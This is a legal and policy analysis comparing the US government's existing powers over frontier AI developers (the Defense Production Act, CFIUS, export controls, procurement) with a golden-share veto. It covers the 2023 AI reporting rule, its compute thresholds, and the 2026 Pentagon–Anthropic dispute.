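# Emergency powers, procurement and a state veto share: how much control the US government already has over AI developers

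## Existing powers and a veto share: what is being compared

The US government has several legal powers over private companies that it can use on AI developers. It can make a company fill government orders ahead of other customers' orders, forbid it to send technology abroad, block deals involving foreign interests, refuse to buy from it, and bar defense contractors from using its products. Congress created most of these powers with other industries in mind. In 2025 the government gained a different kind of control over US Steel, a special share that lets it block certain company decisions. The question is what a similar share in an AI developer would add to the powers the government already has.

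### Latent levers and veto shares

How much control the government already has depends partly on what its powers accomplish when nobody uses them. A latent lever is a legal power that influences a company because the government could use it, whether or not it does. Baker observed in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) that having an authority available sometimes gives officials enough leverage to get what they want by consultation. His example is the vaccine effort of early 2021, when the Biden administration appears to have got most of what it sought from manufacturers by talking to them and moving certain contracts up the queue, without invoking its much wider power to allocate materials outright. The example is only suggestive, because the government was also a very large customer and the manufacturers might have cooperated without the statute.

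The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions of American firms for risks to national security, and the president can block a deal. By Baker's count, presidents did so six times between 1990 and early 2021. From 2008 to 2015 alone, companies withdrew 104 notices they had filed with the committee, 62 of them after it had opened a full investigation. Some of those companies probably refiled on new terms or lost interest for commercial reasons, so 104 probably overstates the number of deals the government stopped. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the power's effect comes before any president signs an order. The Defense Department put the same kind of pressure on an AI developer in February 2026, when it gave Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, an ultimatum based on powers it had not yet used.

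A veto share, or golden share, lets its holder block certain company decisions, however small the holding. These decisions, called reserved matters, require the holder's consent and are listed in the company's charter, the founding document that sets out who may decide what. They might include a merger, the sale of a division or a move of the headquarters abroad.

Unlike a veto share, a tenth of a company's common stock normally gives the government about a tenth of the votes, and the other owners can outvote it. The US government has been buying enough of these ordinary stakes that a Senate defense panel moved in 2026 to add safeguards to the Pentagon's equity investments, create an oversight board and require briefings, as Williams reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The government can hold a veto share with or without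 such a stake.

The legal route differs as well. When Congress grants a power by statute, it writes a trigger into the law. An official finds that the facts meet the trigger and issues an order. The company then obeys or goes to court, where a judge can check whether the finding supports the order and satisfies the statute. Baker counts five layers of law behind a priority or allocation order under the Defense Production Act: the Constitution, the act, the executive order that delegates the president's authority, the published regulations and the agency's internal rules. Each layer constrains the official a little and gives the company a possible argument against the order.

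Under a charter veto, the company proposes an action listed in the charter, and the holder consents or refuses. The holder need not declare an emergency or make a finding, and it need not give reasons unless the charter requires them. The government acts here as a shareholder. The company accepted this arrangement when it adopted the charter, perhaps willingly, or perhaps in exchange for something it wanted from the government.

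But this shorter route gives narrower control. A veto holder can stop a merger but cannot order the company to train a model or sell one to the army, because a veto applies only to what the company proposes. The holder can demand concessions in return for its consent, and the veto then begins to work as a latent lever too.

### The existing laws

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, drawing on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, according to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). In 1953 Congress let four of the act's seven titles expire, ending the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three titles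 that remain, Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and issue rated orders, which a supplier must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. Title III lets the president help industry expand through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the authority to survey industry. Its section 721 is the legal basis of CFIUS, which in practice runs as a separate system.

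Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In the past 40 years the act has lapsed twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The law that ended the 2025 lapse extended the act only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defense bill then extended it to September 30, and a stopgap funding act, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to December 11, 2026. A few sections never expire, including the one that gives CFIUS its authority.

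A House bill would extend the rest to September 2031 and narrow Title I, so that the president could use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no companion bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that dislikes the DPA can lobby against it each time it comes up for renewal, whereas a charter provision does not expire unless it includes an expiry date.

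Over the same decades, Congress has gradually expanded the statutory meaning of "national defense", as Neenan and Nicastro note, and recent presidents have used the act for pandemic supplies, clean energy, minerals and natural gas. Critics such as Grabow, in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), argue that a wartime measure has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention under both parties. Baker is more comfortable with the act's breadth. He grants that Congress drafted the law for steel and tanks but concludes that it reaches the technologies that make up AI. Both agree that "national defense" no longer limits the act to weapons and closely related goods.

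The government has three other sources of power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency. An export control is a rule or order that requires a government license before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. Officials can also use procurement, the government's own purchasing, to write conditions into contracts or exclude a supplier. In the severe case, they exclude it through a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that bars the supplier's products from government systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

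### What a government might want from a developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five of their activities matter most to a government that wants to make them do something or stop them from doing it.

The first stage is training, in which the developer runs a very large computation on thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks or months. Officials might want to halt a run they think is dangerous, find out what the company is training, or claim some of the computing capacity for public use. Baker suggested in 2021 that the government might use Title I to get priority access to cloud computing in a crisis.

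A developer decides whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A government worried about cyberattacks might want the release delayed or restricted, but it might also want its own agencies to have the model early.

Military sales raise a different conflict, because the state usually wants more than the developer offers. A developer can decline to sell to the armed forces, or sell on terms that rule out certain uses. Officials may want the product without those terms.

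Access to model weights is perhaps the most sensitive of the five. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. A government will want to keep them from foreign rivals and may want its own copy.

Last, a developer can change hands. It can merge, take on a large foreign investor, or restructure itself so that different people control it.

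The existing laws cover these activities unevenly. CFIUS can address a change of control only when the buyer is foreign. Export controls apply to weights when they cross a border or reach a foreign national. Title I covers what a company supplies and to whom. Congress wrote none of these laws to stop an American company from training or releasing a model inside the United States, so an official who wanted to do that would have to stretch a statute beyond its purpose. A veto share could cover any of the five activities if the drafters listed it as a reserved matter, but the government could use the share only to block that activity, not to require it.

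### Five tests

A wartime statute and a clause in a company charter are awkward to compare because they come from different branches of law. They can still be compared on five points: what each power can reach, what triggers it, how fast it works, who can challenge it, and what public evidence it leaves.

Reach means which companies a power binds and what conduct it governs. The DPA applies to any "person", which includes individuals, corporations, partnerships and associations, so the government can use it on a developer, the developer's cloud provider or a chip supplier. Title I covers every kind of contract except employment contracts. A veto share binds only one company, and only on the listed matters. Reach also includes whether a power compels or forbids conduct, since the two are useful for different things.

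The trigger is the condition that must hold, or the finding an official must make, before the power becomes available. Triggers vary a good deal even within one act. For a rated order, the president need only consider the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. Title III requires seven determinations, by Baker's count, including that industry cannot or will not provide the capacity in reasonable time without help. A veto becomes available when the company itself makes a proposal, so the government does not choose the timing.

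How quickly the government can use a power depends on practice as much as on law. According to Baker, the Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, through offices and forms that contractors know well. The allocation power is in the same section of the same act, but the executive branch appears not to have used it since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for a reserve fleet. An official who wanted to use it now would first have to settle basic questions about its scope. Baker suspects that the breadth of the wording makes presidents hesitate. CFIUS has legal deadlines measured in days. A veto can be faster than any of these, because if the charter requires consent and sets no deadline for an answer, the holder can block a decision by not replying.

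Section 706 of the DPA gives federal district courts jurisdiction over disputes under the act and lets them issue injunctions, but Baker found surprisingly little litigation outside CFIUS matters. Most of the leading cases date from the 1950s, so a developer that sued would have few modern precedents to work with. He expected AI companies to sue anyway. They might argue that the government had stretched "national defense" too far, ignored the act's own requirements, violated the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or revived a power that had lapsed through disuse. Other customers have less recourse than the developer. If a supplier delays their orders to fill a rated one, section 707 protects it from contract damages. With a veto share, a dispute would naturally be about whether a decision is on the list of those the state can veto, and it is much less clear which of Baker's constitutional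 arguments a company could still raise against a term in its own charter.

Public trace means what an outsider, such as a journalist, a legislator or a rival company, could later find out. Some uses of the DPA leave a good trace. Large Title III projects require written notice to congressional committees, and an interagency committee reports every year on Title I activity. Other uses leave less. The Commerce Department treats all answers to its industry surveys as confidential. The annual CFIUS reports that Baker examined gave the number of notices and investigations but not the number or nature of the conditions CFIUS attached to deals. An informal request, in which officials ask a company for something without citing a binding order, may leave no record beyond an email or a phone call. A refusal under a veto share would at least be recorded in the company's files, but no refusal would be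 recorded if managers expected one and dropped the plan before asking.

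## Compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the government require developers to answer questions, which is the mildest use of the act against them. President Biden used that power on AI companies in October 2023. The reporting rule that followed lasted about fifteen months and raised most of the legal questions that a harsher use of the act would raise.

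### How section 705 works

Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. He does not have to declare an emergency first, as *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out. The president has delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it.

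Before BIS demands information, officials must define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The demand is normally a survey that companies must answer, but the statute also lets officials issue a regulation or a subpoena, require a company to keep records, inspect its premises and take sworn testimony. The company can keep its original documents on its premises if it supplies copies certified under oath, and a person under subpoena has a right to a lawyer.

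If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal to comply with section 705 is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is a serious risk for whoever decides to refuse.

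A company can request confidential treatment for the information it provides. Officials cannot then disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. Section 705 does not list which other agencies may see the information.

The U.S. Code also provides that the president keeps this power for two years after the act lapses. But section 705 is among the sections that expire, so a company that received a demand during a lapse could dispute the president's authority to make it.

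Until 2023 BIS used the power mostly for industrial base assessments, which are studies of one industry at one point in time. A typical survey covers employment, suppliers, finances, production and research spending. The bureau had last studied the American AI sector in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.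 Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

Companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and possessed the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and any steps they took in response. Until the government published its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and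 the model's ability to copy itself.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

"Large enough" needed a number, and so did "dual-use". The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly. In the meantime it supplied three thresholds:

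- 10^26 operations, in total, to train a model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in one data center with fast internal networking

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. The model thresholds are for the total number of operations in a training run, while the cluster threshold is for speed, in operations per second.

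### The thresholds in chips and days

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order. Its main data-center version has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 10^15. A cluster therefore needs about 100,000 of these chips to reach 10^20 operations per second.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A cluster just large enough to meet the cluster threshold can therefore produce a reportable model in about a month.

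| H100 chips | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.9 days |
| 25,000 | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 1.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 42 minutes |

A company with 25,000 chips would be far below the cluster threshold but could train a reportable model in under four months. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, so a university or a small biotechnology firm could cross it with rented chips.

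These figures depend on how one counts operations. Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and this doubles the H100's figure. The chip is also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Using either the sparse or the 8-bit speed would lower the cluster threshold to about 50,000 chips. The order did not specify which speed to use. The Commerce Department's proposed permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It did not specify the number format, so a company with 60,000 H100s might have had to ask whether it was covered.

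### From the first survey to revocation

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. That day, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, publicly described it as a requirement to tell the government about every new large language model and share the safety results. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that the department had collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers before it proposed the permanent rule in September.

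The contents of those responses are not public. The order lists the topics, but according to Bullock and colleagues, the government had published no further details of the requirements by July 2024. Much of the first round probably concerned plans. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the lowest model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

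The proposed rule would have made the survey recurring. Every quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The questions would have to cover the order's three topics but could also cover anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

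The department took comments until October 11, 2024. It had not finalized the rule by mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the quarterly reports had begun.

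Nobody seems to have challenged the requirement in court. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned its legality, but no one had sued by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues. As the Biden administration ended, Mehra (2025) was still discussing how courts might rule, in the Mercatus Center policy brief *Executive Orders on AI*. The lack of a lawsuit is poor evidence that companies thought the demand lawful, because they had other reasons not to sue. BIS expected the permanent rule to take all new respondents together about 5,000 hours a year, or roughly $1 million even at $200 an hour. The answers were also confidential, and a developer that sued would have drawn attention to its own safety tests.

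The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 unchanged. Another president could order a similar survey without asking Congress, though an order of June 2026 relies on voluntary review instead. Developers deciding what to share voluntarily therefore have some reason to consider that the government could still compel them to report.

### Whether the order stretched the statute

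Mehra, who argues against the order, accepts that section 705 is broad and would give the president significant discretion over reporting by AI developers. But the information must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the act, which she reads as a law meant to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. Past presidents mostly used the act to meet shortages and other tangible needs. She argues that AI is not in short supply and that a rule collecting test results from the largest models looks like preparation for regulating them.

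Mehra adds two arguments from case law. The first is *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had issued under a procurement statute with similarly broad wording. The court required a clear link between the order and the statute's purposes. The second is the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless it said so clearly. Mehra grants that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and that nobody has put a dollar figure on the AI order's costs. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours makes the claim of great economic significance look weak, although the estimate leaves out any cost from delayed products.

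The textual defense is simpler. Congress wrote "any person" and "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and it defined national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock and colleagues think the government would need to show at most that the information is relevant to national defense under that definition. They argue that a law about production can cover safety, because testing is part of making any sophisticated product. They cite a 2018 survey of suppliers for the C-17 military transport aircraft, also conducted under section 705. The survey's report includes more than ten pages on physical and cyber security spending.

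In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department tries to supply the link that Mehra finds missing. It argues that manufacturers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and security software already use AI models and will want to build more powerful ones into their products. It says the government therefore needs to know how many companies can make such models, whether the models are reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. With that information the government can decide whether to stimulate development, which is a recognizable use of the act. Finally, officials want to know about dangerous capabilities so that they can prepare for adversaries who might exploit them, though this reason is less closely related to production.

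The disagreement comes partly from reading different sections of the order. Mehra ties the reporting duty to concerns about discrimination, labeling of AI-generated content and lost jobs, but these come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 itself covers training security, weights and tests for dangerous capabilities, and it cites national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra also suggests that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. To be lawful in her view, such an order would have to show a concrete link to defense capabilities, identify specific threats and tie its measures to tangible needs. Much of section 4.2 could probably have met that standard with better drafting.

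The government would find it harder to defend the duration of the reporting duty. Earlier surveys collected information once, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. Bullock and colleagues call this unusual, though they find the main legal objections unconvincing. They also note that when President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected to peacetime collection of industrial data under section 705 as an intrusion into American businesses. That objection has been somewhat weaker since 2003, when Congress amended the section to expressly authorize studies of the industrial base. The older part of the section also lets the president require "reports and the keeping of such records", which is hard to read as allowing only a single questionnaire.

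The January 2024 survey would probably have survived a lawsuit. The quarterly rule was more vulnerable to a legal challenge, particularly its open-ended provision allowing questions about any safety matter. BIS planned to administer the rule under the existing paperwork clearance for industrial surveys, which shows that the department was directly extending an old program to a new purpose.

### The 10^26 threshold in 2026

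In 2024 the threshold was meant to catch the next generation of models, but much of that generation falls below it. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's internal data on how its models have improved over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Drawing on that article, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

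Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less than 10^26. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on social media, the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The comparison with the 2024 proposal is therefore fair, since BIS also defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the thread, pointed out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

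So a rule based only on the size of each training run would now miss most of one leading developer's output, including models that a government would want to know about. The 2023 order partly addressed this in two ways. A company with a large cluster had to report it regardless of what it trained there. And under the proposed rule, a single training run above the threshold would have let the government ask a company about all its work on dual-use models. But a developer that stayed under both thresholds would have had nothing to report, however capable its models were.

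The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold, since the order required it to keep the conditions up to date, but a lower threshold would have covered more companies with unremarkable models. An alternative is to measure the model instead of the computation. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as one basis for common limits on development. Developers already track it. But reinforcement learning does not affect it, so a reporting rule based on loss alone would miss whatever a model gained at that stage. Kaplan also sees drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

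### What officials could do with a report

Under a working reporting rule, the government would have learned who was training large models, where the chips were, who held the weights and what the companies' own testers had found. It otherwise gets this information from press releases, leaks and voluntary disclosures. It would also have had some early warning of training runs, because a notice due on April 15 had to include those planned up to October 15.

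However, the notices could give advance warning only of runs that a developer had already planned. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1. At the rate worked out above, it would reach 10^26 operations on about May 30. The next notice would be due on July 15, and the answers to BIS's questions could arrive a month or more after that. By then the company might have released the model.

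Even a perfectly timed report would not have given officials the power to stop a developer. Section 705 penalizes refusing to answer, so a developer could report that its model gave real help with biological weapons, describe its safeguards, and release the model the next day without breaking the rule. Officials would need Title I of the act to make the company supply something, and they would have to persuade the company or find another law if they wanted it to hold the model back.

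## Compelled sales and allocation under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, and Title I lets it demand products and services. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use Title I against Anthropic, but the government dropped the threat without issuing an order that a court could review. The strength of the government's case would have depended mostly on what it demanded. The law is fairly clear about demands for faster delivery of an existing product, but much less clear about demands to change the product or the terms of its sale.

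### The powers in section 101

The act's main provision, section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511), lets the president give a government contract priority, which makes it a rated order. Baker explains that the Defense Department uses two ratings, DO and DX. DX is for the most urgent orders and needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of ordinary commercial work. A contractor with a DX order can require priority from its subcontractors, so an order to an AI developer could also apply to the company that rents it computing power.

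The president can also require a company to accept and perform such contracts if he finds it capable of doing so. Baker thinks the wording leaves open whether this covers new contracts or only orders under existing ones. The priority clause covers performance "under contracts or orders", and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. The next clause refers to "acceptance and performance", and the word "acceptance" would add little if the company had already agreed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the broadest view, that the government can impose new contracts even for things a company does not ordinarily make.

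Allocation, the widest of the powers, lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The government used these powers somewhat more during the pandemic than Baker's account of later disuse suggests. In April 2020 FEMA used the allocation power to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, also counts the redirection of medical supplies, vaccines and test kits under Presidents Trump and Biden as a use of the act's wider powers, though none of the uses described here involved software.

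To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and that the government could not meet defense needs without disrupting the normal market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the text Baker quotes applies them only to control of the civilian market. The narrower reading fits practice better, since the Defense Department could hardly establish scarcity for each of its 300,000 rated orders a year.

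### Refusal, penalties and liability

A rated order is compulsory, but Commerce Department regulations let suppliers refuse one on some grounds. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13, a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or an order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". An AI developer could argue both that it does not sell an unrestricted model and that its usage policy is an established term.

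A supplier cannot rely on either ground for refusing a rated order because, as Rozenshtein notes, the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The Defense Department can place rated orders on its own authority, but to remove a supplier's grounds for refusal it would need help from Commerce or an instruction from the president, whose direction overrides that of any agency.

Willfully disobeying an order is a crime under section 103, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as for refusing to answer a section 705 survey. Section 707 protects a company that obeys from claims for damages, even if a court later declares the order invalid. Obeying first and suing afterward is therefore much safer than refusing. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 study of existing oversight powers, expected that if Anthropic contested a formal order,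 it would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

Baker reads the liability protection in section 707 as covering contract claims but not tort claims, in which someone sues over an injury. If a model supplied under a government order contributed to a death, the developer might still have to defend itself in court. Baker thinks the risk is greater when the order is for something that the company does not ordinarily make or that relies on new technology.

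The act also provides ways to get a developer's help that, unlike a rated order, the developer is free to refuse. Under section 708, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and protect them from antitrust enforcement, as FEMA did in August 2020 for medical supplies. Title III provides funding. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million of it for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), and Baker had suggested using it to guarantee purchases of labeled data for military AI. The Defense Department has also relied on Title III to buy shares, although the Congressional Research Service points out that the act does not explicitly authorize equity investments. In July 2025 the rare-earths company MP Materials announced that the department would buy $400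 million of its preferred stock.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract that included Anthropic's usage policy, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Under that wording, a supplier cannot prohibit a use that the law permits, so Anthropic would have to drop both limits.

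On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would invoke the DPA to compel it to provide its technology on those terms. Rozenshtein concluded from the available reporting that Hegseth probably meant Title I.

The memorandum suggests that the department wanted one rule for every supplier, with the law as the only limit on use. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, later defended the department's general position. He argued that buying for national defense always involves uses that someone may dislike, and that this does not make the government punitive.

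After Anthropic kept its limits, the administration stopped trying to compel the company and began to exclude it. Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026), and a supply-chain-risk designation followed. These measures were hard to reconcile with a Title I order, which would have rested on the claim that national defense needed Claude. Rozenshtein had pointed out this contradiction before the deadline, when Hegseth was already calling the company a supply-chain risk while threatening to compel it to sell.

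The DPA threat did not get the government what it wanted, even though officials can gain leverage from an authority without using it. A company with weaker legal arguments, or one more dependent on government contracts, might have given in. The arguments a developer can make depend a good deal on what the government demands.

### Faster access to the existing model

If the department had asked only for faster service from Claude on its existing terms, its requests would have been processed before other customers' when the system was busy. Rozenshtein considers the authority to require this well established because the government regularly uses priority ratings in defense procurement, including for software and IT services.

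The developer could still dispute the price and the conditions of use, because a priority rating changes the order in which a company serves its customers but does not obviously change either of those terms. Baker notes that the act does not require a company to accept less than fair market value, though he finds it unclear how to set that value in an emergency. A developer with no current government contract could also question whether the president can impose one.

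These objections would probably not delay the government for long if the developer already sold the same service commercially. But priority would not have resolved the February dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which was about permitted uses, not waiting times.

### The same model without contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude as it was, but without the restrictions in the contract. The government's best argument is that removing them does not change the product, because the model's weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale differ. If the government relied on the priority power, Anthropic could refuse on the ground that its usage policy was a regularly established term, and the Commerce Department would have to override that ground. Allocation is more direct, since the president can allocate services "upon such conditions"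 as he thinks necessary.

Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. On this view, Claude without restrictions is a product the company offers to nobody, and section 101 does not clearly let the president demand a new product. Baker supports the point about section 101, writing that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply, the law should state this clearly.

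The company could also dispute the government's reading of "conditions". When officials ration copper, they impose conditions on whoever receives it, such as using it for ammunition. The Pentagon would be using the same word to remove conditions that the seller had set. The wording is broad enough to allow this, but the Korean War rationing that Rozenshtein describes is not an example.

Both sides have arguments under the major questions doctrine, which Mehra had already raised against the reporting rule. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's recent decision against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs as a sign that courts distrust large claims of power based on ambiguous wording. The government could answer that Congress wrote the DPA specifically to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so the Act plainly authorizes some compulsion. One supplier's contract may also be too small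 to count as a major economic question. The political significance is greater, because the dispute is about who sets the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government, which seems right on the text alone. The Pentagon's case was weaker on the facts, because it had other suppliers willing to accept its terms and was calling this one a security risk. Those facts would give a judge reason to doubt that the order was necessary, though one who deferred to whatever the president "shall deem necessary" might not examine them closely.

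The Pentagon might also have gained less than it expected from winning on this demand. Developers build some safeguards into a model during training, so the model could keep refusing certain tasks even after the company removed every restriction from its terms.

### A retrained model

The government might therefore demand that the developer retrain the model to remove those safeguards. The act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and officials could argue that retraining is such a service. They could also cite the view of FEMA and Homeland Security that a company may have to supply things it does not ordinarily make.

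The argument that this is a new product is much stronger here than for a change in contract terms, because the developer would have to do new technical work and produce a model with different weights and behavior. The developer could cite the regulation's exemption for "a service not performed" and Baker's point about clear authorization. The pandemic does not give the government a clear precedent either. General Motors and Ford, which do not ordinarily make ventilators, partnered with companies that do, and according to Baker, the government settled such questions case by case.

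In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones, relying on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that courts use to fill gaps in their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government was asking the court for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The comparison only partly helps an AI developer resisting a DPA order, because the DPA expressly grants power to compel companies and the All Writs Act does not. Even so, Rozenshtein thinks courts might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

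Retraining also raises a First Amendment question that the other demands mostly do not. If a developer's choices about what its model will do are editorial choices, an order to reverse them could compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government would answer that it wants a working tool and does not care what the company expresses. Lower courts would have little guidance in choosing between these arguments.

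Title I does not cover contracts of employment, so an order would bind the company but would not oblige any particular engineer to stay. Baker recalls that Google employees balked at working on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. A developer that lost the people who knew how to train its models could obey the order in good faith and still deliver a poor product.

Retraining has the weakest legal basis of the demands the government might make. The government would have to win in court on the statute, and probably on the Constitution too, and then rely on the losing company to cooperate.

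### Computing capacity for the state

In a war, or after a rival's sudden advance in AI, the government might want the developer's chips to run its own work, rather than the developer's model. Baker suggested this use of the act in 2021, but worried that nobody knew how the allocation power would apply to it.

The statute fits this demand better than it fits the dispute over usage terms. Section 101 covers facilities, such as data centers, and services, such as cloud computing. The government would not be asking anyone to make a new product or endorse a message. Rationing chips between military and civilian users also resembles the rationing of metals during the Korean War.

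The developer might have little say, because many AI companies rent much of their computing power and the government could send its order to the cloud provider. The developer's work would then have to wait, along with that of other customers, and section 707 would prevent the developer from recovering contract damages from the provider.

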